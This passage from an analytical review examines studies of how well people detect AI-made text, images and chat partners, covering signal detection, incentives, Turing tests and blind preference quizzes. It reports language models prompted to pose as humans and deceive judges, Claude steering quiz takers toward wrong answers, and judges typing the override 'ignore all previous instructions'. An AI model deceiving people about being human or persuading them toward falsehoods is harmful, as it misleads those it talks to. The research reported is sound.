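| United States | 74% and 72% | 74% and 78% | 73% and 70% |
| Germany | 77% and 59% | 71% and 79% | 68% and 59% |
| China | 58% and 55% | 61% and 61% | 68% and 63% |

In every country and medium, participants rated more than half of the AI items as human. They could barely tell AI items from human ones, except in German audio, where the AI voices may have sounded robotic. The generators date from 2022 or earlier, so these figures are a poor guide to detection today, but they show how much the criterion can vary when judges have to guess the share of AI items. Americans rated about a quarter of the items as AI-made and Chinese participants between 35% and 43%, but both groups' overall accuracy was close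 to 50% in all three media.

Those percentages don't necessarily show what share of the items people believed were AI-made. Someone who can't tell the items apart and thinks a quarter are AI-made will make the fewest errors by calling all of them human. But people often match their answers to the mix they expect, and the survey's results would fit that habit. They would equally fit a reluctance to call anything fake without good evidence. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by asking participants before and after the test what share they think is AI-made.

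Telling people what share of items are AI-made may not have the same effect as letting them discover it. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* cites earlier work in which expectations from experience and from instructions affected search differently. Telling participants that one in a hundred images is AI-made is therefore an imperfect substitute for a setting in which people have gradually learned that AI images are rare.

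### Applying results to another base rate

Percent correct transfers less well than any other measure to settings with a different share of AI texts. The American participants in the survey rated 73% of human texts and 70% of AI texts as human, for an accuracy of 51%. With those same rates, they would be right 68% of the time if a tenth of the texts were AI-made and 34% of the time if nine-tenths were. By Bayes' rule, the share of "AI" verdicts that are right also depends on how common AI texts are.

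Hit and false-alarm rates carry over to a different share of AI items only if the criterion stays the same. That assumption may be reasonable for people who don't know the true share and get no feedback, but the experiment with political speeches suggests that the mix of items can affect even them. When the criterion is likely to change, d′ is a better starting point, because a researcher can use it to calculate a range of results under several possible criteria.

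Even d′ can change with the base rate. If rare targets make people look less carefully or give up sooner, their sensitivity really falls. The calculated d′ can also change with the criterion if the bell curves for human and AI items have unequal widths. Suppose the AI curve is 1.5 times as wide as the human one and the peaks are 1.35 human standard deviations apart. A judge who calls 25% of human items AI will have a calculated d′ of about 1.1. If the same judge becomes strict enough to call only 2.3% of them AI, the calculated d′ will be about 1.6.

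The AI items may also differ, for instance if AI images are rare because only skilled forgers make them. In that case, the researchers need to change the items as well as the formula.

Testing people at a realistic base rate avoids some of these assumptions but requires many more judgements. If one item in a hundred is AI-made, 100,000 judgements include only 1,000 of AI items. An alternative is to use many judges and show each one a long run of human items followed by a single AI item. Weatherford and colleagues describe a similar study of IDs by Bindemann and colleagues. Some participants saw 24 mismatches among their first 49 pairs and others saw none, then everyone judged the same kind of mismatch on the 50th. Those who had seen no earlier mismatches did better on that last pair.

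Weatherford and colleagues object that the items in the final mismatches were more alike than those in the earlier ones, so people who had seen many obvious mismatches may have been less prepared for a subtle one. A similar test with AI items should therefore draw the early and final AI items at random from the same source. It should also include a group whose final item is human, since otherwise a rise in suspicion would look like better detection. This design still measures only people who are asked to judge. Groh and colleagues used a separate experiment to find out whether people raise doubts without being asked.

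## Experiments on the pay, attention and skill of participants

Incentives can affect judges' criterion as well as their effort. Payment also matters for the human-made items, because researchers often hire people to make them, and an AI system can easily match a poorly paid beginner who has only ten minutes.

### How payment affects judges

Judges on flat pay earn the same for a careful answer as for a random click. Suppose attentive judges are right 70% of the time and one judge in five clicks at random. The group will score 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 50%, or 66%. Inattention moves scores towards 50%, so AI output seems harder to detect than it is for attentive judges. Researchers can find many careless judges by asking a question about the content of each item.

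*Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a review of 88 papers on how people make decisions with help from AI, found that 47 mentioned both base pay and a bonus for participants. Performance bonuses most often depended on accuracy.

Unlike a bonus for each correct answer, a bonus for reaching a threshold may not reward every improvement. In *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information*, some participants could earn 50 cents for judging 13 of 16 news headlines correctly and $1 for judging 15 correctly. Someone who is right 58% of the time has only about a 5% chance of reaching 13. Improving to 65% accuracy raises that chance to about 13%, so the bonus is still a weak reason to try harder.

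Researchers can also make one kind of error cost more than the other, which shifts the optimal criterion as an uneven base rate does. Suppose half the items are AI-made and a miss costs a judge three times as much as a false alarm. The judge then loses the least money with a criterion of ln(1/3)/d′, which is −0.81 instead of 0 for the judge with a d′ of 1.35 in the earlier examples. The hit rate rises from 75% to 93%, the false-alarm rate rises from 25% to 56%, and accuracy falls from 75% to 69%, although the judge's ability has not changed.

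Penalties influence the answers more when the judge is worse at telling AI items from human ones. With the same penalties and a d′ of 0.5, the judge should label 99% of AI items and 97% of human items as AI. Unequal penalties make sense in a study of moderators or examiners if one kind of error is more serious than the other in their work, but the results are hard to interpret unless the researchers report the penalties and both error rates.

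### Ability or incentives?

Köbis and Mossink paid their judges for accuracy because they had found no earlier version of Turing's test that did so. When judges scored 50% on the poems in the first study, Köbis and Mossink concluded that detecting AI text is "not a matter of incentives but ability". Their experiment cannot establish this, because every judge in the detection task could earn the reward and there was no group without it for comparison.

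The reward was also small. The €0.50 depended on one pair, which the researchers drew at random from the ten. A perfect judge could therefore expect to earn only €0.25 more than one who guessed, about what these participants earned in a little over a minute.

A later experiment, *Fooled twice* (Köbis, Doležalová and Soraperra, 2021), did randomise the reward. It showed 210 people 16 short videos each and told them that half were deepfakes. One group could earn £3 if a randomly chosen answer was correct, another read a warning about the dangers of deepfakes, and a control group received neither. On average, participants judged 9.24 of the 16 videos correctly with the reward, 9.34 with the warning and 9.11 in the control group. Sensitivity and criterion did not differ significantly between the groups.

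Köbis and colleagues concluded that people fail to detect deepfakes because they are unable to, not because they lack motivation. But the reward did not increase participants' self-reported motivation. In all three groups, most participants rated their motivation at 6 or 7 out of 7, which the researchers acknowledge left little room for it to increase. Because most participants were already trying, the experiment provides little evidence about how money affects people who are not.

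The result is also consistent with a modest effect. The 95% interval for the effect of the reward, estimated from the spread of individual scores, runs from about −3 to +5 percentage points. Because participants were right only 57.6% of the time overall, an improvement of five points would be substantial.

The reward also gave people little reason to correct their bias. They called 67% of the videos authentic, although they knew that only half were. With the same sensitivity and a neutral criterion, their accuracy would have been two points higher, at about 60%, which would have added six pence to their expected bonus.

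Experiments on news and misinformation suggest that bonuses help most when extra effort can produce more evidence. In *Lateral reading and monetary incentives to spot disinformation about science*, participants could search the web before judging a post, and those who could earn a bonus spent longer and were more accurate. However, *The motivation and consequence of fact-checking behavior* reports that a bonus raised accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points, which was not significant, while the chance to check facts raised it by 18.5 points. The bonus made no significant difference even for people who could check.

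Large rewards may even worsen participants' performance. The Harvard Graduate School of Education describes research by Lu and Schneider in which the prospect of high pay made people worse at detecting misinformation, unless they had an AI system's analysis.

It is therefore plausible that ability matters more than money for willing judges who have only the item as evidence. This conclusion is much less secure for someone who scrolls past a video, or for a journalist who could look for the original photograph.

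Payment may also affect how well judges estimate their own ability, but the evidence conflicts. Judges in Köbis and Mossink's first study, who earned nothing for a good estimate, were overconfident. Those in the second study could earn €0.50 for estimating their score correctly, and their estimates were accurate on average. The second study also used different poems and asked for the estimate after the test instead of before it. Participants in the deepfake experiment could also earn money for a good estimate, but they still overestimated their scores.

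### Judges who know AI writing well

Differences in skill can be far larger than any effect of pay in these experiments. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, asked nine freelancers to judge articles from American newspapers and magazines alongside AI articles with the same titles and similar lengths. They earned about $2 per article, whether or not they were right, and received no feedback. They had to explain every answer in a paragraph, which made it hard to answer without reading the articles.

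Four of the freelancers did not use language models for writing. On the first 60 articles, they had an average hit rate of 56.7% and a false-alarm rate of 52.5%, for a d′ of about 0.1. The other five often used such models to write or edit. Their hit rate was 92.7% and their false-alarm rate was 3.3%, for a d′ of about 3.3.

Both groups received the same flat pay, so money does not explain the gap. Experience with AI writing is a likely reason, but the researchers could not assign it at random, and people who write and edit often may also be more careful readers. The less experienced judges treated any unusual word as a sign of AI, while the experts knew which words the models overused, such as "testament" and "crucial". Yet the less experienced judges rated their confidence at 4.0 out of 5, not far below the experts' 4.4, so asking people how sure they are is a poor way to find good judges.

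The way the researchers found their experts could have exaggerated the result. They began with five people, noticed that one scored almost perfectly, and recruited four more with similar backgrounds. But the five experts then judged 240 new articles, including some from other models and some designed to avoid the clues the experts had listed. Their majority verdict was right on 299 of the 300 articles overall.

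Individual experts were less reliable. One took informal language as a sign of a human author and identified only five of 30 articles from OpenAI's o1-pro model, then none of the 30 disguised ones.

Russell and colleagues provide strong evidence that some people could detect AI articles from the models of 2024. They tested too few judges to show how many frequent users are this good. Even skilled judges can be wrong in most of their "AI" verdicts when AI articles are rare. If one article in a hundred were AI-made, only about 22% of a typical expert's "AI" verdicts on articles like the first 60 would be right.

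### What changed when analysts had training

Professional experience in weighing evidence may not make participants more accurate. Before a half-hour lesson, the 32 US intelligence analysts in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* were about as accurate as members of the public who had judged images from the same collection. Each analyst judged one set of 40 images before the lesson and another set of 40 after it, and two groups of analysts saw the sets in opposite orders.

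According to the paper, the lesson raised accuracy by 9 percentage points, mainly because accuracy on real images rose by 14.2 points. Accuracy on AI images rose by only 4 points, which was not significant. If that were right, the analysts would have become more reluctant to call an image AI-generated, as well as better at telling real and AI images apart.

The accuracy of each group, which follows from the paper's regression results, gives a different picture.

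| Images | Accuracy before the lesson | Accuracy after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Real, set A | 67% | 71% |
| Real, set B | 61% | 63% |
| AI, set A | 78% | 87% |
| AI, set B | 77% | 84% |

On the same images, accuracy rose by about 3 points for real photographs and 8 for AI images. The figure of 14.2 is the difference between the two groups' changes in accuracy on real photographs. Accuracy rose by 10 points in the group that moved from set B to set A and fell by 4 in the group that moved from A to B. Both groups had the lesson, so most of this difference probably arose because the real photographs in set A were easier.

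Averaged over the two sets, the hit rate rose from about 78% to 86% and the false-alarm rate fell from 36% to 33%, so most of the improvement was on AI images. This agrees with the paper's own signal detection analysis, in which the analysts became significantly better at telling the images apart (d′ rose by 0.36). Their criterion, which measures how readily they answered "AI", moved by 0.12 towards "AI", but this change was not significant.

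Some of the gain could have come from practice rather than the lesson, because no group judged both sets without a lesson in between. The analysts also took the test straight after the lesson, and might later forget what they had learned.

### Ratings and choices that cost something

Incentives raise a different problem in preference tests, which have no correct answer to reward. Participants lose nothing by rating an item, so they may use the rating to express a general opinion of AI. Researchers can test whether that opinion affects behaviour by making participants give something up for the item they say they like.

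In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) had 654 US adults read the first part of a short story by OpenAI's GPT-4. Half were told that AI had written it, and the other half were led to believe that the author Jason Brown had. The researchers then asked how much of a 50-cent bonus participants would give up to read the ending, and how many minutes they would spend copying out text for it. A randomly drawn price decided whether they got the ending. Because their offer did not set the price, participants had no reason to overstate or understate what the ending was worth to them.

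The AI label lowered ratings of the story's quality by 0.28 standard deviations but made almost no difference to what people offered. The two groups' average offers differed by 0.2 cents and 0.04 minutes, and their reading times by about 2%. None of these differences was significant. Even participants who said they would pay more for human writing did not offer significantly less when they had seen the AI label.

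This is good evidence against a large effect of the label on behaviour in this setting, but it does not show that ratings are unrelated to behaviour. Across participants, a rating one standard deviation higher was associated with an offer 4.8 cents higher. At that rate, a fall of 0.28 standard deviations would lower offers by only about 1.3 cents, which the study was probably too small to detect.

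The setting may also have hidden an effect of the AI label. People halfway through a story may want to know how it ends, whoever wrote it, and the label might matter more when they choose what to start reading. The experiment used only one story, and the stakes were low. Abel and Johnson add that the offers were private, whereas some people might pay extra for human work to show others what they value.

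### Effort on the human side

Low pay and short deadlines can lower the quality of the human items as much as the quality of the judging. The novices in Köbis and Mossink's first study took about 11 minutes to write a poem and answer some questions, with a possible prize of €2. Readers still preferred the novices' poems to GPT-2's poems 57% of the time. In the second study, which used professionals' poems, readers preferred the human poems 65% of the time. The studies differed in other ways, but the results fit the expectation that AI compares less well with better writers.

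A test with hurried novices can support the claim that AI matches what people produce quickly for a small fee. That comparison may be right for a website that buys cheap text, but it does not show what people can do when the work matters to them.

One remedy is to pay the people who produce the human output when they succeed. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) did this in a test of persuasion, reported in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. Participants took a quiz with two possible answers to each question while chatting to a partner who tried to steer them towards one of the answers. The partner was either Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant, who earned a bonus for success. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, so they had a reason to resist bad advice.

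| Answer the partner argued for | Followed Claude | Followed a paid human |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| Incorrect | 45.7% | 35.4% |
| All questions | 67.5% | 59.9% |

Claude's advantage over people with money at stake is more convincing than an advantage over people with no reason to try. But the study had no unpaid human persuaders, so it cannot show whether the bonus made people more persuasive. The paid persuaders wrote an average of 14 words per chat, compared with Claude's 70. They may have made little effort despite the bonus, or they may have been unable to type as fast as Claude.

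When Liu and colleagues analysed five features of the language together, Claude's greater use of absolute words such as "completely" was a significant explanation of the result, but message length no longer was. Claude's lead was about 13 percentage points on the first question and shrank by about one point with each further question, so a shorter quiz would have made Claude look more persuasive.

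The human persuaders came from the same online pool as the quiz takers, so the result compares Claude with paid online participants, not with experienced salespeople or negotiators. A stronger design would randomly vary the persuaders' bonus and time limit, and include people who persuade for a living. If human performance kept improving with better pay or more time, the original comparison would have understated what people can do.

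### Participants who secretly use AI

A bonus for good work also rewards cheating. A writer can ask a chatbot for a story, and a judge can paste a text into an automatic detector. *ChatBench* (2025) notes that participants in a pilot study that paid for correct answers might have looked them up on Google or ChatGPT.

Makers who use AI contaminate the human sample. Suppose judges label 76% of AI items and 26% of truly human items as AI, but a fifth of the supposedly human items are AI-made. The measured false-alarm rate is then 0.8 × 26% + 0.2 × 76%, or 36%, and d′ falls from 1.35 to about 1.07.

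Judges who secretly use AI can raise a group's score. In Russell and colleagues' test, the commercial detector Pangram caught 98% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 2% of the human ones. If one judge in twenty used such a tool while the others guessed, the group would score about 52%. In a large study, researchers could mistake that for a slight human ability to recognize AI text.

The simplest precaution is to ban AI use. Liu and colleagues told participants that they would be excluded if they used AI tools or searched the web. Researchers can also record what participants do. The registered plan for *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets* includes recording keystrokes, mouse movements, copying and pasting, switching between browser tabs and time on the page. It also uses participants' own reports and automatic text detection. The study randomly varies base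 pay, bonuses, penalties and tools that discourage AI use, so it could show whether higher pay reduces or increases cheating.

No single record is conclusive, because a writer can type out a chatbot's text by hand and a judge can photograph the screen with a phone. Researchers can also look for signs of outside help in the answers. In the *ChatBench* pilot, participants used a chatbot that the researchers provided. In 63 of the 66 cases where someone replaced a wrong answer with a correct one, the new answer matched that chatbot's, which suggests that outside help was rare. In a detection test, researchers could run the items through popular detectors and check whether any judge makes the same unusual mistakes as one of the detectors.

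Participants may admit to using AI if they can do so without losing their pay. *Detecting AI-Generated Text in Online Survey Responses*, another registered study, plans to compare such reports with automatic flags on the text. Using these flags to exclude human items from a detection test is risky because a detector also flags some genuine human writing that resembles AI output. Removing that writing leaves only the human items that are easiest to recognise, so the screening itself would raise judges' scores. Excluding writers for what they did, such as pasting in a whole paragraph, largely avoids this problem.

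## Live conversation tests

In a live conversation test, judges exchange messages with a partner, then say whether it is a person or an AI system. Unlike judges of finished items, they choose the questions, so two judges may get very different material from the same chatbot if one asks about the weather and the other sends a string of nonsense. A judge's skill and effort therefore affect both what they see and how they interpret it.

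*GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024) compares people who asked the questions with judges who only read the transcripts. The questioners were right 64.8% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-4, reading a sample of the same conversations, was right 36.4% of the time. Part of that gap may come from using a model as the judge, but human readers were less accurate on longer transcripts. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people identified human discussions among finished group chats 61% of the time, and chat length made no significant difference.

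The human partner's behaviour also affects the results. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), one judge was completely certain that a real person was an AI system. The person had replied slowly and would not say where they grew up. *Human or Not?* (2023) describes an online game of short chats that attracted more than 1.5 million players in its first month. *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* (Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria, 2025) points out that some of these players answered as they thought a chatbot would. This would raise the false-alarm rate even if the AI systems did not change.

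### The three-party experiment

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran the best-known recent conversation test at the University of California San Diego. They released the first results in 2025 and a fuller version in 2026, titled *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. Their participants were 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific. Each played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human partner.

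In each round, the judge used a split screen to chat with a person and an AI system at the same time, then chose the one that seemed human. Rounds could last up to five minutes. The median round lasted 4.2 minutes, with eight messages in each conversation, about four from each side. The software delayed the AI system's replies so that speed would not give it away. Judges did not learn after each round whether they had been right.

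The researchers tested the language models GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI and LLaMa-3.1-405B from Meta. They also included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple written rules, as a check on the judges and the design. If the judges could not tell even ELIZA from a person, a good score for a language model would mean little.

All three models received a minimal instruction that they were about to take part in a Turing test and had to convince the judge that they were human. It also included recent news and the rules of the game. In other rounds, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa also received a persona instruction to act as an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The table gives the share of games in which judges chose the AI system as the human.

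| AI system | Students | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The result for GPT-4.5 with the persona is solid. It comes from 254 games, and each judge faced that system only once, so a few unusual judges could not have produced it. The 95% interval is about 67% to 78%.

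LLaMa's result is less clear, because its 56% average combines two groups that differ by 19 points. Jones and Bergen count LLaMa as having passed with the students too, since 45% is not significantly below 50%. But the interval for the students runs from about 36% to 55%, so they may have been able to pick out the real person as often as 64% of the time. The ELIZA check does not settle this, because detecting a crude program does not show that the test could also detect a slight ability to recognise a good one.

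Students did better than Prolific participants against every system, by 6 to 21 points. Jones and Bergen suggest that students could use shared knowledge, such as campus lunch spots, to recognise each other. A judge in a three-party test can succeed this way without noticing anything wrong with the AI system.

### What the persona changed

With the same model, interface and pool of judges, adding the persona instruction took GPT-4.5 from losing most of its games to winning nearly three-quarters of them. The claim "GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test" is therefore incomplete unless it mentions that instruction. The minimal instruction had already told the model to pass as human, so the persona mainly added what sort of human to be. Bergen's explanation, in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, is that the models can appear humanlike but are less able to work out what that takes.

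The more relevant result, with or without the persona, depends on the target claim. Fraudsters can write a persona once and reuse it in any number of chats, so the higher figure, with the persona, suits a claim about what they could do. The lower figure is closer to how human a chatbot seems without coaching, but it is perhaps still too high, because even the minimal prompt included an instruction to deceive.

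Jones and Bergen chose the persona after an exploratory study of five prompts and seven models. They then tested it on new conversations without picking the best ones, so lucky outputs from the first study could not inflate the final score. That score covers only one persona, and another might do much better or worse.

A persona can also change what judges expect. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) note that the chatbot Eugene Goostman posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which may have made judges more tolerant of its mistakes. They see a similar device in Jones and Bergen's 2024 experiment, where the prompt told GPT-4 to be young and sassy, not very knowledgeable and bad at maths. In the three-party experiment, GPT-4.5 played an introverted teenager who used slang, while the human partners had no persona. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that people might have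 matched GPT-4.5 if they had played the same role. Giving that persona to a random half of the human partners would test this.

### One partner or two

A three-party test is a paired task that always includes one person and one AI system, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. A two-party test is a single-item task in which the judge talks to one partner and calls it human or AI. The result therefore depends on the judge's criterion and on how often the partner is an AI system. Turing described a version of the two-party test in 1952, with a jury instead of a single interrogator.

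In their 2024 two-party test, Jones and Bergen randomly assigned each judge to talk to a person, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 or ELIZA, so about three in four judges talked to a machine. Judges called GPT-4 human 54% of the time, not significantly different from 50%, and the researchers concluded that it had passed.

But 50% is not a natural benchmark in a two-party test, because the score also depends on how readily judges suspect AI. The better comparison is with real people, whom judges called human 67% of the time, significantly more often than GPT-4. In the terms used for other detection tests, the hit rate for GPT-4 was 46% and the false-alarm rate was 33%, so

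d′ = z(0.46) − z(0.33) = −0.10 − (−0.44) = 0.34

Judges with that sensitivity would be expected to pick out the person about 59% of the time in a three-party test, giving GPT-4 a win rate of about 41%. Despite the paper's title, its judges could distinguish GPT-4 from a person to some extent.

In a three-party test, a win rate well above 50% means that judges noticed a difference between the AI and the person but drew the wrong conclusion from it, as with the below-chance scores for generated faces. GPT-4.5's win rate of 73% converts to a d′ of about −0.87 for the judges, compared with 1.04 for ELIZA. They separated GPT-4.5 from people almost as consistently as they separated ELIZA from people, but with the labels reversed. Anyone who knew this could have identified the real person 73% of the time by choosing the partner who seemed less human.

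People can share a mistaken idea of how humans and chatbots write, so a machine can score above 50% even in a correctly run test. Rahimov and colleagues disagree, arguing that a machine should never score above 50% and that such a score shows that researchers ran the test incorrectly. Jones and Bergen think GPT-4.5 matched the judges' idea of a human better than real people did. They add that some people would also beat others if two humans competed, so a high win rate does not put GPT-4.5 outside the normal human range. This is a fair defence of the claim that GPT-4.5 can pass as a person, but not of the claim that it is indistinguishable from the people in the study.

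### Longer chats and other replications

Jones and Bergen repeated their experiment with 15-minute games. 205 new Prolific participants played 396 games, with a median of 22 messages per conversation. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, so the researchers used GPT-5 with the same persona. Judges chose GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%.

Because the model changed, we can't tell how longer chats would have affected GPT-4.5. The comparison is better for LLaMa and ELIZA, whose win rates among Prolific participants were about ten percentage points lower in the longer games than in the five-minute ones. Neither drop is statistically significant alone, but together they suggest that the extra time helped judges somewhat. Judges still could not reliably identify the person against either language model.

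Temtsin and colleagues got a very different result at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. They set no time limit, and judges took about 14 minutes on average. The judges correctly identified GPT-4-Turbo in 36 of 37 games. The team also ran Turing's baseline game between a man and a woman, in which judges were right in only 16 of 37 games. GPT-4-Turbo clearly failed by Turing's standard, because judges made far fewer mistakes about the machine than about the man.

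The researchers suggest that short time limits may explain why other systems have passed. Their own data offer little support for this, because all four games that ended within five minutes also ended in a correct answer. With only one error in total, the study could hardly have found an effect of time. The prompt is at least as plausible an explanation for the different results. The researchers told GPT-4-Turbo to answer in formal language, whereas Jones and Bergen's persona used slang. They also told the model to pause before answering, which a language model can't do unless the software delays its messages. The experiment is good evidence that GPT-4-Turbo fails the test with that prompt, but it does not overturn the results for GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Temtsin and colleagues also describe an experiment by Restrepo Echavarría in which judges identified ChatGPT-4 in nine of ten seven-minute games.

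Rahimov and colleagues tried to measure how much a stricter test helps judges. In the simple version, participants chatted with one partner for two minutes for a flat fee of $0.50. In the enhanced version, they had five minutes with a person and an AI system, and the judge and the human partner could each earn another $0.50 if the judge was right. A short quiz also screened out people who had not read the instructions. With a prompt that told the model to act human, judges' accuracy was 44% in the simple version and 71% in the enhanced one. Without that prompt, it was 68% and 93%.

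The payment, time, quiz and number of partners all changed at once, so these figures do not show that paid judges do better. The scores also measure different things. The 44% in the simple test is a hit rate, because the partner was always an AI system, whereas the enhanced score is accuracy in a paired task. With only 31 judges, the enhanced score's interval runs from about 53% to 84%. The model, Llama 3.2 1B, had about one four-hundredth as many parameters (adjustable internal values) as the LLaMa model that Jones and Bergen used.

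Conversation tests now also use video. *首次通过“视频图灵测试”，新AI模型在视频对话中的表现几可乱真* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report, describes a test that the US company Tavus ran on its own model, Griffin-Lite. After a one-minute video call, 26 of 54 people (48%) took the model for a person, compared with 2.4% for the company's previous system. The earlier system serves the same purpose as ELIZA, since its low score shows that participants did not take every caller for a person. But the report gives no score for real people on such calls. If participants took nearly all real callers for people, a score of 48% would mean that they could often tell the difference.

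Most of these studies test only a few systems. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) used 37 AI agents, 1,916 human judges and six tasks, including conversation. Testing a range of systems supports a general claim about AI better than testing one model with one prompt.

### Gullible judges or ordinary chats

Critics object that short tests measure how easily people are fooled. People have long attributed human qualities to simple programs, a tendency known as the ELIZA effect. Most judges in the three-party experiment also questioned their partners only lightly, making small talk in 61% of games and testing knowledge or reasoning in only 12%.

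Carelessness alone cannot explain GPT-4.5's score, however. Suppose every judge who was wrong about ELIZA was guessing. Guessers are wrong half the time, so ELIZA's 23% would mean that 46% of judges guessed. If the same share guessed about GPT-4.5, they would account for 23 points of its 73%. The other 50 points would have to come from the 54% of judges who were attentive. They would have chosen GPT-4.5 about 93% of the time, which would be even harder to explain than 73%.

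Some judges chose ELIZA as the human because they thought an AI system would not be so rude or sarcastic. Judges who knew more about AI systems might not make this mistake.

Little is known about whether skilled judges would do better in live chats. The Loebner Prize, an annual contest, used expert judges and games of up to 25 minutes, and no chatbot ever won its silver or gold medal, but it ended in 2019, before the current generation of chatbots. In Jones and Bergen's data, people who said they knew more about language models or used chatbots more often were no more accurate. But self-reports are a weak measure of skill, and the experts who recognised AI articles so well in Russell and colleagues' study had specific experience of writing and editing with these models.

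Judges' accuracy may depend on what they ask. They were most often right when they sent something bizarre or tried a "jailbreak", such as telling the partner to ignore all previous instructions. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful. But better judges may have been more likely to use the unusual tactics. Researchers could test this by teaching the tactics to a random half of the judges, and could also randomly assign different payment and feedback conditions.

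The main reply to the gullibility objection is that short chats with untrained judges resemble a common situation, since people often exchange a few messages online with strangers they know nothing else about. Jones and Bergen (2024) argued that their results probably set a lower limit on deception in such settings, because their judges knew the partner might be a machine and had no other task than to look for signs of one.

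That argument is convincing for brief, casual text chats, which a two-party test matches more closely. It is weaker when someone has a lot to lose. Someone asked for money by a new online friend can insist on a phone call or check the friend's story over several weeks. Jones and Bergen suggest tests of an hour or more to learn how well AI systems could keep up that kind of deception.

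## Blind and labelled preference tests of creative work

In a preference test, judges say which work they prefer instead of trying to identify which one is the AI's. AI output has won several such tests of creative work, including some against well-known authors. How to interpret a win depends on the length of the passages, who read them and who the readers thought had written them.

### Five pairs in a newspaper quiz

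In March 2026, the *New York Times* published an online quiz by Kevin Roose and Stuart A. Thompson. Readers saw five pairs of short passages and chose the passage they preferred from each pair. SmarterX's *The New York Times Pitted AI Against Legendary Authors* reports that 54% of the more than 86,000 people who took the quiz preferred the AI-written passages.

The AI system that wrote the AI passages also chose the human ones, as mleddy (2026) points out in *AI or Humans?*. The Times asked it to choose a piece of strong writing and then "craft its own version using its own voice". That description doesn't include how many versions it wrote. *Problems with AI prose*, a post on the forum LessWrong, identifies the system as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and lists the readers' choices. The table adds the length of each passage.

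| Author of the human passage | Words in the human passage | Words in Claude's passage | Readers who chose Claude's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cormac McCarthy (literary fiction) | 50 | 58 | 50% |
| Ursula K. Le Guin (fantasy) | 67 | 74 | 49% |
| Carl Sagan (science writing) | 55 | 65 | 65% |
| Hilary Mantel (historical fiction) | 56 | 69 | 44% |
| Elizabeth Bishop (poetry) | 55 | 69 | 48% |

Readers slightly preferred the human passage in three pairs and split evenly on a fourth. Claude's average share was 51%, or 48% without the Sagan pair. The 54% figure is probably the share of people who chose Claude's passage at least three times out of five, since the quiz ended by telling each reader which kind of writing they had preferred.

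With 86,000 readers, chance differences between readers hardly affect the result, but there were only five pairs. If the five were a random sample of such pairs, the 95% interval for Claude's average share would run from about 41% to 61%.

The passages in a pair also differed in subject. Bishop describes a fish on a hook, while Claude's version describes the burial of an owl. McCarthy's passage is a speech about war, and Claude's version is a conversation about a ruined church. Readers may therefore have chosen a subject or an opinion rather than a style. One commenter on the LessWrong post preferred Claude's passages to Sagan's and Mantel's because the commenter thought the human authors were wrong about the facts.

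The quiz takers were people who came across the quiz and wanted to take it, not a sample from a defined population, so their choices can't be generalised to all readers, or even to all Times readers. The quiz's introduction, which Briefly's *Who's a Better Writer* reproduces, also told them beforehand that many readers prefer AI writing in blind tests.

Some people who took the quiz treated it as a test of whether they could detect AI writing. The instructions asked them to choose the passage they liked best, however it was written, but the political scientist John Tures reports in *Can Human Writers Compete with Humans Using A.I. To Churn Out Material?* that he got "60 percent right". The quiz's feedback encouraged this reading by describing people who had preferred the human passages as either attuned to great writing or "a lucky guesser".

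The quiz supports the claim that many people like 60 words by Claude at least as much as 60 words by a celebrated author when neither passage is labelled. It is weak evidence that readers in general prefer AI writing.

### Three stories per source

In the experiment described earlier from *Bot or not* (Sears and Weisberg, 2026), 1,682 adults each read one of six stories by people or ChatGPT. The researchers told half the participants that a person had written their story and the other half that ChatGPT had, regardless of who had written it. This crossed design separates the effect of the text from the effect of the label.

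Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026) reports that participants rated the AI stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement, and that believing a person had written the story added a further 3%. The highest ratings went to AI stories that participants thought a person had written, according to The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026).

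The label effect is smaller than the AI stories' lead but better established, because the same six stories carried both labels, so an unusually good story would raise the ratings under both. The AI stories' lead could easily come from which six stories the researchers used, since 6% would be only about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale with an average near 5.

Other experiments found the opposite. Down To Earth reports that more than 2,000 people who rated human stories and three ChatGPT narratives generally found the human ones more absorbing, however the stories were labelled. Appel, Malecki and colleagues divided 380 readers among 100 human and 100 AI stories, about two readers per story, and the AI stories were again less absorbing. Using 100 AI stories instead of three gives a much better basis for a claim about ChatGPT's stories in general, although the study tested an earlier version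 of ChatGPT.

In two follow-up experiments with about 900 people, Sears and Weisberg showed each participant a human story and an AI story on the same theme and asked which was human. Participants were right 39% of the time in one experiment and 52% in the other. If each experiment had about 450 participants, 39% is clearly below the 50% expected by chance, as accuracy was for poems and generated faces in earlier studies. Participants with more experience with AI systems did better, but those more familiar with fiction did not, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

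### Trained writers and general readers

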